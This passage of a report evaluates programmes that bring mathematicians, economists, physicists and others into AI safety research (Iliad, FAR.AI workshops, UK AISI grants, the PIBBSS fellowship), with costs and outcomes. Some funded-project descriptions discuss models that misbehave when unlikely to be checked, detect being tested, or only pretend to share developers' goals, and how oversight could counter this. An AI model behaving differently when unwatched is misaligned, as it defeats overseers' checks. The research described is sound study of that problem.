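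In 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with two new programmes, a month-long taught course called the Intensive and a three-month research fellowship with a mentor. Iliad selects students for the Intensive mainly on mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and gives each of them $5,000 for travel and housing. That allowance alone is more than Open Philanthropy contributed per attendee at the 2025 conference. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants to the first course, held in London in April. The bar was not especially high. Iliad told one person who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough.

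Participants in the April course generally recommended it, but they told Iliad that the teaching was uneven, and some doubted the choice of topics. Staff finished writing almost every module in the last two days before teaching it. According to Iliad, the number of applicants per course still rose tenfold between April and September, and about 37 people took the August course. Iliad attributes the interest mainly to its outreach and the course's novelty.

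The August course began at Lighthaven on 10 August, three days after the 2026 conference ended there, but Iliad's announcement had set an application deadline of 22 June, six weeks before the conference opened. A physicist persuaded by the conference could still have applied for the October course by 24 August, or for one of the three extra fellowship cohorts that Iliad added for late 2026. Counting how many attendees did so, and how many of them were new to alignment, would be an easy way to test whether the conference recruits anyone.

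### Workshops where researchers already are

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, has often held its workshops where researchers were already travelling. Its *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* had 129 participants on 21 July 2024, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main annual meetings in AI. About 250 researchers came to an open social event afterwards, and nearly 100 joined an informal unconference the next day.

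A researcher who has already flown to Vienna for ICML can try the subject for a day, or just an evening, with no further commitment. The social event drew almost twice as many people as the workshop, which suggests that a smaller commitment attracts a wider group. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, relied on the same advantage. But most people at ICML are machine learning researchers. The Vienna panel agreed that a purely technical approach to AI safety was not enough and that the field needed economics, law and social science, but few experts in those subjects would have been there.

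A one-day programme also leaves little time for difficult mathematics. The Vienna programme had 11 invited speakers and a dozen short talks, while a participant at ILIAD can spend an afternoon on one proof and return to it the next morning. But theorists at a FAR.AI workshop meet people who might use their results. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remained disconnected from experimental work, and discussed how theory could become more useful to the researchers who do it. The two-day event in March was the latest in a series that, according to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop*, had already been held in five other cities.

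ILIAD's organisers make nearly the opposite complaint, that machine learning conferences favour near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment and are a poor venue for abstract, long-term work on alignment. Both complaints are plausible, but a mathematician choosing a first problem would benefit from hearing Shah's objection early, and is less likely to hear it at a conference of theorists.

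FAR.AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for 28 September 2026 to bring AI safety to academics at Harvard, MIT and other universities. Attendance was by invitation, although others could apply. The organisers hoped to show researchers specific open problems and to connect AI safety with computer science, economics, political science and governance, but they did not mention mathematics or physics.

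An economist at MIT could attend such a workshop for a single panel and be back in the office that afternoon. Participants who work nearby can meet again the following week, whereas people who start a collaboration at ILIAD may live on different continents. The Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, may help academics whose colleagues do not take AI safety seriously. But such a workshop depends on whom the organisers know or think to invite, and it mostly serves universities whose students and staff already have good access to funding and advice. It is also too recent to know whether participants have changed their research.

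A one-day workshop held alongside a large mathematics or physics conference might be the easiest way to reach mathematicians and physicists who have never read LessWrong. It would take as little of their time as the Vienna workshop took of machine learning researchers', and those who became interested could then spend a week at ILIAD.

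## The UK AI Security Institute's grants to researchers from other fields

A mathematician who becomes interested in AI safety at a conference still needs funding for the months of work that follow. UK AISI has provided such funding through two programmes. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants, announced in 2024, were seed grants for studying how AI affects society. The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, made larger awards for alignment research.

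### Seed grants for systemic safety

Systemic AI safety means protecting society and the infrastructure it relies on from the risks of using AI. A researcher might study how a hospital would notice that an AI system had started giving bad advice, rather than how to build a system that gives better advice. In May 2024 the institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, invited proposals from researchers "in any field" with a host organisation in the UK. Its goal was to build a community of researchers focused on the subject, according to its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024).

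Applications opened that October. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes ministers' plans to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the initial budget as £4 million, enough for 20 full grants, rising to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute told applicants that it particularly wanted to find groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated".

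More than 300 applicants sought grants. Over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, at most about 7% of applicants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the project leads but not their disciplines. The projects are counted below by the field of the first-named lead, and a few of the classifications are judgement calls.

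| Field of first-named lead | Awards | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 7 | Bibi, Bronstein, Du, Ehsan, Hawes, Liza, Miceli-Barone |
| Other computing and engineering | 6 | Kogias, Lu, McGill, Serb, Sheil, Zaidi |
| Social science and security policy | 4 | Babuta, Bentley, Macrae, Neff |
| Health and workplace safety | 2 | Shuaib, Thomson |
| Law | 1 | Keers |

About two-thirds of the projects therefore had a lead from outside AI. Social scientists did better than they had in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Gina Neff, a sociologist at Queen Mary University of London, received a grant to study how workplaces can counter risks from AI. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, who had studied how airlines learn from near misses, received one to work out how to investigate AI incidents. None of the first-named leads appears to be an economist or a mathematician.

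Ruth Chang, a philosopher known for her work on hard choices, co-leads one of the AI projects with Nick Hawes, an Oxford roboticist. Suppose you cannot say whether a career in law or in music would be better for you. If the two were equal, an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, but for most people it would not. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A system that scores every option and picks the highest cannot represent this, whereas one that recognised parity might leave the choice to a person. Chang developed the idea long before the grant, but how to build it into a machine is a new question, so the project looks more like redirected research than relabelled research.

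Some of the other projects fit awkwardly under AI safety as most people in the field understand it. They include one on guiding investment strategies and one on the privacy of smart wearable devices. The institute had deliberately made the scope broad, covering education, the media, law and health. That helped it reach new disciplines, but it also let a privacy researcher apply without changing their research much.

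### What came after the seed grants

The institute's two main measures of success for this first phase were whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase and whether grantees reached a shared understanding of the subject. To help with this, it required grantees to attend regular meetings and present unfinished work.

The institute does not appear to have announced the second phase. Its *Grants*, written in 2025 while the 20 projects were under way, describes a separate Challenge Fund for security research. That fund had the same £200,000 maximum, and applicants had to propose work that would not otherwise happen. The institute also encouraged applicants it had rejected for a systemic grant to try the Alignment Project. Neither gives successful grantees a next step, and a grant is only a seed grant if larger funding can follow it. The projects were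 to last 12 months, so most should have ended by mid-2026.

The scheme may have offered a rare chance to measure the grants' counterfactual effect. The AI Safety Institute warned applicants that it might use partial randomisation in drawing up the shortlist. If it did, chance alone decided which of some similarly good applicants were shortlisted. But only about a quarter of shortlisted applicants won grants, so if 20 borderline applicants were shortlisted at random and 20 were not, perhaps five of the first group received one. If those five had all changed research direction and nobody else in either group had, the difference between the groups would have been barely statistically significant.

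### The invitation to newcomers

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Open Philanthropy had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government welcomed applications from people "just beginning to explore" alignment as well as from experts, according to its notice, *The Alignment Project*.

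The institute organised its research agenda around what newcomers already know. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists 11 priority areas, from information theory to cognitive science. Each contains questions for people in a particular discipline, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to skip to their own subject. Every project must aim either to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if they attempt them, or to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

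Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is one of the less obvious subjects on the list, but it offers ways to check a claim made by someone who knows more than you do. For example, a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

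Theorists call this an interactive proof. People may need something similar to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. The AI Security Institute also recruited a cognitive scientist, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, and another complexity theorist, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University.

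### What a grant pays for

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists awards of £50,000 to £1 million. Even half the maximum would pay for a small team, which few of the 2015 grants could do. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced one award that supports five full-time researchers for two years. They will work under three established AI researchers and study whether a model can detect that it is being tested.

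Grantees could also ask for computing power, with up to £5 million in cloud credits available in total, according to DIGIT. Each had a research sponsor, an institute employee who would follow the project, typically through monthly calls. The sponsor's advice may help an outsider more than the money. A senior economist can usually find funds for a research assistant, but can't as easily find a colleague who knows which ideas alignment researchers have already tried and why they failed.

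The rules suited established academics better than beginners. The AI Security Institute refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). It told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Lead applicants also needed an employment contract for the length of the grant, which excluded most PhD students, although Hobbhahn had found students more receptive than professors. A grant could pay a student to work on the project but not for a whole four-year doctorate. A professor could be new to alignment, but would have to learn the subject from the research sponsor or in their own time.

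### How the institute chose 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short expression of interest with a rough budget. That is a short time for someone new to alignment, especially in August. To pass, a proposal had to satisfy the institute's research sponsors on all five criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, the practical use of the results, and the team's ability to do the work. The timetable allowed about a week for this review. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and gave the others no individual feedback.

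Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks working with a sponsor to refine the research plan, the budget and the account of how the work would make AI safer, and submitted a full proposal by 15 October. Expert reviewers assessed the proposals before a board chose which to fund. The sponsors took no part at this stage, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. The institute had expected to notify applicants by 19 November, and announced 60 projects the following February. The projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

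At most 7.5% of applicants won a grant, compared with about 12% in 2015. The institute rejected seven applicants in eight at the first stage, and 59% of those who reached the second stage succeeded. Outsiders got expert help only after persuading an alignment researcher, on a short application form, that their idea was relevant. Someone who has never read a paper on alignment may well be bad at that, even if the idea is good.

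### Money awarded or money available?

The average grant size depends on whether UK AISI awarded all of its £27 million in the first round. When it announced the winners, it described this sum as the funding available, consisting of the original money plus another £12 million, and promised a second round for the summer. That wording suggests it had kept some money back. By August 2026, however, it stated that it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round.

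If the Institute awarded all £27 million to 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. If the first round used only the original £15 million, the average was £250,000. The August statement is more explicit and probably the better guide, but the £27 million may include cloud credits as well as cash. Without £5 million of credits, the average would be about £370,000.

Governments, charities and companies provided the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Some partners paid for particular projects; CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported the Canadian winners (CIFAR, 2026). Academics who want to study AI companies' products independently may be uneasy about OpenAI's share, though the institute's staff ran the competition.

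In March 2026 the institute expected to take applications for a second round that summer, but by August it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, and said it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who needed a year to find a workable question have therefore missed the only round so far.

### Two economists and the problem of oversight

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have spent much of their careers on mechanism design when the rule-maker knows little about what the participants believe, and on the related problem of information design, or how much to let the participants find out.

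An invented example shows how information design could apply to AI. A developer can check only 30% of the tasks it gives a model, and the model behaves well only when it estimates the chance of a check at 50% or more. If the model can always identify which tasks will be checked, it behaves well on those 30%. If it never can, it estimates the chance at 30% every time and always misbehaves. But the developer can attach the same warning to every task it will check and to three-sevenths of the rest. Warnings then appear on 60% of tasks, and the developer checks half of those, so the model behaves well on all of them. That is twice as many as when the model could identify every checked task, with no extra checking.

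The trick might fail if the model could remember earlier tasks and learn which warnings were genuine. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues propose to study what they call memory design. Developers can make an AI system remember or forget, which employers can't do with staff, and this may create new ways to shape the system's behaviour. According to UK AISI, the team will also model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs result.

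The work on memory looks like redirection, because economists studying human agents have had little reason to ask what happens when an employer can erase a worker's memory. The work on preferences is harder to judge, because economists have long studied how firms learn what their customers want and could add AI to their models without changing them much. Bergemann had also co-authored a 2025 paper on AI before the grant, but it was about how to price access to language models, not about safety.

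When the papers appear, a reader could check whether the research has changed direction by replacing "AI system" with "employee" throughout. If the results still hold and would interest the same economists, it probably has not. Such a model also has to assume that an AI system forms beliefs and responds to incentives much as a rational person would. If the economists tested that assumption with people who train AI systems, that would be further evidence of a real change.

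### A physicist's method for training neural networks

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, works on string theory and cosmology. Her project partner, Surya Ganguli, also trained in physics and now studies neural networks and the brain. Their proposal is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training.

An ordinary optimiser works rather like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height stands for error. The ball comes to rest in a valley, but which one depends on where it started and on small chance events along the way. Under Energy Conserving Descent, the ball has no friction, so it does not settle and can roll out of a valley where the error is high. Its equations of motion slow it down where the error is low, so it spends most of its time there.

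This could be useful for safety because the ball's position follows a known probability distribution. If two valleys have the same depth and shape but one has three times the volume, the ball should be in the larger one three times as often. If the larger valley corresponded to a model that only pretended to share its developer's goals, the developer would know before training how likely that model was, and could try to make it less likely by changing the equations.

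Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method on larger networks. They will also test whether a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the components that relate each word to the others, speeds up training. They then want to find out whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Singular learning theory gives some reason to worry that training will favour the simpler ones.

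The project redirects less research towards AI safety than it first appears to. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca published the method in 2022 as a general-purpose optimiser. Anyone who trains neural networks would like a faster and more predictable optimiser, including a company with no interest in safety, so much of the proposed work could have gone ahead without being described as safety research. Only the attempt at steering addresses a new question about alignment. If the grant ends before the team gets that far, it will mainly have funded existing research.

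Ganguli was not new to the field either. Open Philanthropy had funded him to work on interpretability, in the same programme that supported Michael Wellman. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates those awards to April 2022. He is therefore a weaker example of recruitment, but the project is probably stronger because Silverstein has a partner who knows what alignment researchers want to learn.

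### How many of the grantees were new to alignment

UK AISI has published the names of all its grantees. The institute and the grantees' employers have also described at least eight of the projects in enough detail for a rough estimate of which researchers had worked on alignment before. The table below is based on their best-known publications and earlier grants. "Related" means work in a neighbouring area, such as privacy, robustness or learning from human preferences, that the researchers did not mainly present as alignment.

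| Leads | Field | Earlier alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | AI | Yes |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | AI | Yes |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics | Ganguli only |
| Bergemann and Morris | Economics | None apparent |
| Duchi, with Van Roy and Johari | Statistics and operations research | Related |
| Van Roy | Operations research and AI | Related |
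| Kong | Statistics and machine learning | Related |
| Jiang | Statistics and machine learning | Related |

Two of the eight projects had at least one lead who was clearly new to alignment. At the same rate, 15 of all 60 projects would have one. Including the four projects whose leads had done only related work raises the count to six of the eight, or 45 of the 60. Even 15 may be too high, because both projects with clear newcomers were among the three that the institute chose to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and none of the other five had a lead from so far outside the field. With so few cases, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

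The statisticians show why counting outsiders is a poor way to measure redirection. John Duchi and his colleagues at Stanford will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. In the other project, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. He has worked on reinforcement learning for many years, so he is hardly an outsider to AI, but his question is more clearly about safety than anything in the proposal for a better optimiser. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang are fellows, describes both as AI researchers.

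At an average of £450,000, fifteen projects with newcomers would have cost about £6.8 million. This is not obviously wasteful, since economists who study other sciences have found that changing a scientist's direction takes a lot of money. But the full amount should not be counted as the cost of recruiting newcomers, because some, like Silverstein, already had a method they wanted to try on neural networks.

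### The October 2025 conference

The institute also planned an Alignment Conference in central London from 29 to 31 October 2025, partly to introduce alignment to theorists who had never worked on it. Attendance was by invitation, and some help with travel costs was available. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, advertised the conference on a discussion board for users of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check.

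Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, explained that a core aim of both the conference and the grants was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other areas of theory and software verification working on safety, including people who had never done so. He thought Lean users in particular could prove that the software on which AI safety depends is free of certain kinds of security flaws, or turn mathematical results about safety into proofs that a machine can check.

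Irving chose a better place to find newcomers than the forums where ILIAD advertises. One user replied, "Why complexity theory?", and Irving sent a link to the research agenda. The connection between complexity theory and AI safety is evidently not obvious even to people with the right skills, and it is easier to explain over three days than in a chat message.

The conference came too late to help anyone apply for the first round of grants. Expressions of interest had closed seven weeks before it began, and full proposals were due two weeks before. It could still introduce applicants awaiting a decision to possible collaborators and prepare newcomers to apply the following summer, but the second round did not open, so those newcomers lost the obvious next step. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute had held its conference before its grant round.

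### When the results can be judged

Both grant programmes have reached the first outcome level, since researchers from other fields applied and won awards. The systemic projects should now be complete, so someone could judge them at the second level by reading the papers and setting aside relabelled work. It is mostly too soon to do the same for the Alignment Project. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, so the shortest could have finished in the second half of 2026 and the longest will run into 2028. Each team must submit a final report with its findings and any outputs, such as papers, code or experiments. Judging at the third level will take at least another year.

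For the fourth level, the best comparison group may be the 41 applicants who were shortlisted for the Alignment Project but did not win. They too had a plausible question and several weeks of expert advice. If most of them went on to do the work anyway, the grants changed little. Selection bias would probably make the money look more effective than it was, and the comparison could not measure the value of the advice, because both groups received it. The comparison would still be much better than asking the winners whether the grant had helped. The institute already has contact details for all 101 shortlisted applicants and needs only to ask them in a year or two what they are working on.

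## PIBBSS: a summer fellowship for scientists who already have a discipline

UK AISI would not pay for training, so a biologist who wanted one of its grants had to learn about alignment elsewhere. PIBBSS has paid scientists to do that since 2022. Nora Ammann, whose background is in political theory and the philosophy of science, founded it in 2021 with a colleague known as TJ. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation has since shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

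Its main programme, the PIBBSS Fellowship, resembles a summer placement for undergraduates. It lasts about three months and gives fellows a supervisor, a stipend and a chance to present their work at the end. But most fellows are doctoral students or postdocs, and a few are professors. They already know how to do research, so they can finish a serious project in one summer. They also have more to return to than undergraduates, who have yet to choose a field. A mathematics professor, for example, will go back to teaching mathematics in September unless the fellowship changes their plans.

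### How the fellowship works

PIBBSS recruits from disciplines that study complex or intelligent behaviour, including neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics, law and philosophy. Alumni, former mentors and others who know the programme read the applications and set a trial task, such as writing a research proposal. The mentors make the final choice after interviews. According to PIBBSS (2026), applicants do not need a project in mind, because staff help them develop one during the interviews. This makes applying easier for newcomers than it was at the Alignment Project, which helped only shortlisted applicants.

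In the first year, fellows attended a six-week reading group on AI risk before the summer. Each then worked with an experienced alignment researcher, mostly remotely. They could use an office in Prague. They also joined mentors and guests at two retreats, one near Oxford and one near Prague. The stipend was $3,000 a month.

The organisers made the programme more demanding in 2023. Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then lived and worked together in Prague for six weeks. They wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out what they hoped to find, how it would help and why the project might fail. They presented their results at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. The organisers let a few fellows work without a mentor, but only when they liked the project and trusted the person to work alone, and they thought this went well. This is useful because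 experienced mentors are scarce, though a programme for undergraduates probably couldn't do the same.

In 2024 PIBBSS moved the whole three-month fellowship to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations share. Fellows could now have lunch with people who worked on alignment all year. The organisers dropped the closing retreat to save money, but later decided it had mattered more than they had thought.

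PIBBSS added a track on cooperation between AI systems in 2025. For summer 2026, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing in London. It also planned its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026. For that cohort, it invited applications from linguists, media scholars and others from the humanities, as well as mathematicians and scientists.

Three months is still short for someone changing field, so in January 2024 PIBBSS started an affiliate programme that supports experienced researchers for six months or more. Fellowship alumni can apply, but PIBBSS also looks for affiliates elsewhere.

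### What the organisers reported

PIBBSS has published retrospectives on the first three summers.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | at least 9 |
| Time together | two retreats, optional office | two retreats, six weeks in Prague | one retreat, three months in London |
| Mentor survey | 8 of 10 called it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative | comments only | 6 of 8 rated the outcome 7/10 or higher |

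The 20 fellows in 2022 included five philosophers, four researchers from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience, three from biology, two from economics, a chemist and a computational social scientist. They came from a wider range of fields than the recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards, although there were nearly twice as many of those awards. PIBBSS was still disappointed with its recruitment of political theorists, legal scholars and other theorists of society. It does not appear to have published the number of applicants for any year.

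The organisers judged that between six and ten of the first 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They also claimed a significant counterfactual effect on 12, partly because many had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That reasoning is partly persuasive, because someone who has barely heard of a field is less likely to have been about to join it than the typical applicant to a safety programme. But all 12 had applied to spend a summer on alignment, so they were at least curious, and the claimed effect included a better understanding of the subject as well as career changes. The organisers thought it was too early to judge whether people from such varied fields would stay.

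They were more critical of the written output, because fellows had learned a good deal but published little by the end of the summer. PIBBSS attributed this partly to academic incentives, which led fellows to work towards journal papers when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. Many academics would call the focus on journal papers a strength, since a biologist who hopes to keep a university job needs them and outsiders complain that the field lacks peer review. PIBBSS seems to have moved towards this view, since by 2024 it counted work that was nearly ready to publish among the programme's successes.

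The 18 fellows in 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group. One of them submitted no written work. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024), who ran the programme that year, were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows kept working on AI risk. They mention alumni who taught university courses on safety, joined safety organisations or became PIBBSS affiliates, but give no number.

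Some of the 2023 projects show how a scientist can bring a method from another field. Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which do things as a colony that no single ant could do. He ran experiments to test whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Another fellow reported that methods from computational neuroscience cannot be carried over directly to artificial networks, and that some may be of no use there. This result is useful to later neuroscientists, though results of this kind do not appear in a list of publications.

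For 2024, PIBBSS reported that eight of nine mentors were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and that most thought the mentoring more useful than their usual work. This is some evidence that fellows did good work, since mentors would have little reason to repeat a summer they thought wasted. However, the mentors were rating projects they had chosen and supervised, and the less satisfied ones may not have answered. The ratings also don't show whether the fellows continued.

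### What "placed" means

PIBBSS's broadest claim about careers is that more than 73 alumni went on to work for governments, universities or AI safety labs, or to do independent research. A copy of PrincInt's home page also lists 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities".

"73 alumni placed" is probably close to the number of people who have ever completed a programme, so it may not mean that 73 people found jobs in AI safety. The first three summers had 50 fellows in total, and in its call for 2025 PIBBSS said it had supported about 50 researchers for the full three months since it began. If the 2025 group had about 20 fellows, as PIBBSS planned, the total would be around 70, and a few affiliates would bring it to 73.

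If so, almost everyone has been "placed", because an assistant professor who returns to the same university works in academia, and so does a doctoral student who goes back to a thesis on ants. The number is then evidence for the first outcome level, taking part, although readers could mistake it for evidence of the third. PIBBSS could settle this by publishing a table of what each person did before the fellowship and a year afterwards.

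### From cells to language models

Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 fellowship from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, tools that split the activity inside a language model into thousands of "features". Each feature ideally stands for one idea, such as a day of the week or a line of computer code. People often interpret the features one at a time, as if they were independent.

If that were right, two features that are each active on 1% of words would both be active on about one word in 10,000. Clarke found that features do not occur together at the rate independence predicts, and that a small number of combinations are far more common than the rest. A feature may therefore mean one thing when it is active alone and another when it is active with others, so somebody who monitors a model by watching a single feature could misread it. A biologist who has studied which genes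 are active together would find this problem familiar.

The project is plainly redirection, because nobody could describe a study of language models as existing biomedical work under a new name. PIBBSS cites Clarke's change of field as an example of high counterfactual value, and he was preparing the results for publication at the time. But PIBBSS wrote this before applications for the next summer had opened, which was too soon to know whether he would stay, or whether he would have entered interpretability anyway through one of the many other programmes that teach it.

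### A geometer and the missing constant

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, works on geometric analysis. He spent the same summer on singular learning theory and its formula for free energy, a quantity that an ideal learner keeps low. The formula is roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the amount of data. Liokumovich tried to work out the smaller terms it omits, including a constant that does not grow with *n*.

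The constant can be ignored with unlimited data, but it can matter when data is finite. Suppose two regions of settings have the same error, but λ is 0.1 lower in region A and the constant is 2 lower in region B. With a million pieces of data, log *n* is about 14, so A's advantage is only 1.4 and the learner prefers B. A does not overtake B until there are roughly 500 million pieces of data. With less data than that, the short formula gives the wrong answer about which solution a network would learn.

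He also worked on the prior, the probability the learner gives each setting before seeing any data. A standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, is attractive because it does not depend on how the weights are labelled, but it breaks down for the simplest neural networks. If a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, at every setting some small change to the two weights leaves the output almost unchanged, so the formula gives every setting a probability of zero. Liokumovich extended the prior to such cases.

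PIBBSS thought his change of direction might not have happened otherwise, which is plausible. A geometer in Toronto is unlikely to come across the subject by chance, and the fellowship found him a question that used what he already knew. It is less clear how much the research depended on him. His project concerned minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended this principle to neural networks and proved a result that links it to a version of λ. Urdshals works at Timaeus, so the organisation most interested in the question was pursuing it too.

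Liokumovich's students may matter more than his theorem, because he planned to direct his graduate students and postdocs towards the subject, which a doctoral student who changes field cannot do. PrincInt has since set up two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto with the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*. The topics include the geometry of how networks learn, which is close to his speciality. The positions are a promising sign for mathematics in Toronto, but they do not show that he stayed with the subject himself.

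### A founder, a lawyer and a journalist

PIBBSS mentions Adam Shai, who founded the computational mechanics group Simplex, more often than any other alumnus. Shai had studied the brain for more than ten years, most recently at Stanford, and came to PIBBSS as an affiliate, not as a summer fellow. PIBBSS had an experienced research engineer help him, and believes this greatly improved his experiments. Theorists who move into AI often lack engineering experience because they have never had to train a large model. Ammann has acknowledged that the ideas were already fairly mature when Shai arrived, so PIBBSS probably sped up the work rather than starting it.

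Gabriel Weil more plausibly began his AI safety work at PIBBSS. He was already an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 fellowship, where he studied how courts could make AI companies take account of catastrophic risks. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe after it has happened, and there may be nobody left to sue, so Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. This would give companies a reason to be careful in advance. If an accident did $1 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the company would owe up to $100 million more.

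Weil published the paper, later became a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and credits PIBBSS with giving him his start in the field. That puts him at the third outcome level, and plausibly the fourth. He sits on the PIBBSS board, so he is not a neutral source, but his career since 2023 is documented. The 2015 competition, by contrast, had reached no lawyers.

Shaun Raviv, one of the 12 fellows in 2024, is a journalist. He spent the fellowship reading about AI safety so that he could write about it for a wider public, and he did not become a safety researcher. That may have been a good use of a place, but he was never likely to reach the second outcome level. PIBBSS's retrospectives do not name anyone who tried alignment research and gave it up, although there were probably several among 50 fellows. PIBBSS lists a conference paper on whether reinforcement learning can model how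 learning changes during development as one result of the 2022 fellowship. Judging by its title, the paper belongs more to cognitive science than to AI safety.

Fernando Rosas studies complex systems at the University of Sussex and had published more than 125 papers before joining PIBBSS. When he first looked at AI, he saw engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy, and did not know where he would fit. He says a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 changed that, and he became an affiliate the same year. ILIAD's organisers have not published a similar example. PIBBSS could offer Rosas several months of paid work soon after the retreat, which may be why he went on to join.

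### What a fellow costs

Open Philanthropy made three grants totalling $1,686,290 to PIBBSS in 2025. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes the grants as support for a summer research fellowship for academics. It does not give the number of fellows or the number of summers funded.

The grants came to about $84,000 per fellow if they paid for one summer with 20 fellows, or about $42,000 if they paid for two such summers. PIBBSS told donors that $30,000 would add one more fellow for three months. That is the marginal cost, which excludes staff and other expenses that PIBBSS has to meet anyway. It is the right figure for a donor who wants to add a place, but judging whether the programme should exist at all requires the average.

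The average cost per fellow seems to have risen. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists a grant of $305,000 for the first summer, or about $15,000 for each of the 20 fellows. For 2023, Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* records $239,000 from Open Philanthropy, or about $13,000 for each of 18 fellows. PIBBSS had other donors, so both figures are minimums. It has since recruited more senior people and paid to house them together, which costs more than asking students to work from home.

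Open Philanthropy paid less per person for another fellowship. In the same spring, it gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative $350,000 for a summer fellowship of up to 15 people, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship*. That is about $23,000 each if every place was filled, though other donors may have contributed there too.

An extra PIBBSS fellow costs $30,000 for 13 weeks, or about $2,300 a week. This is slightly less than Open Philanthropy's share of the cost of a week-long place at the 2025 ILIAD conference in Berkeley. A funder choosing between the fellowship and the conference is therefore mostly choosing between a few long visits and many short ones.

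The cost per additional researcher is much harder to estimate. PIBBSS credits the 2024 fellowship with changing the careers of at least three of its 12 fellows: Clarke, Liokumovich and Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist who received a postdoctoral offer as a result and now works at Oxford. If all three claims are right and that share is typical, each additional researcher costs $120,000 at the marginal price, or about $340,000 if the 2025 grants paid for a single summer. Both figures would still be below the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000, and most of those grants went to people who already worked on alignment or something close to it. However, an Alignment Project grant pays for up to two years of research by a team, rather than one person's summer.

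### A funder's case, and the replies

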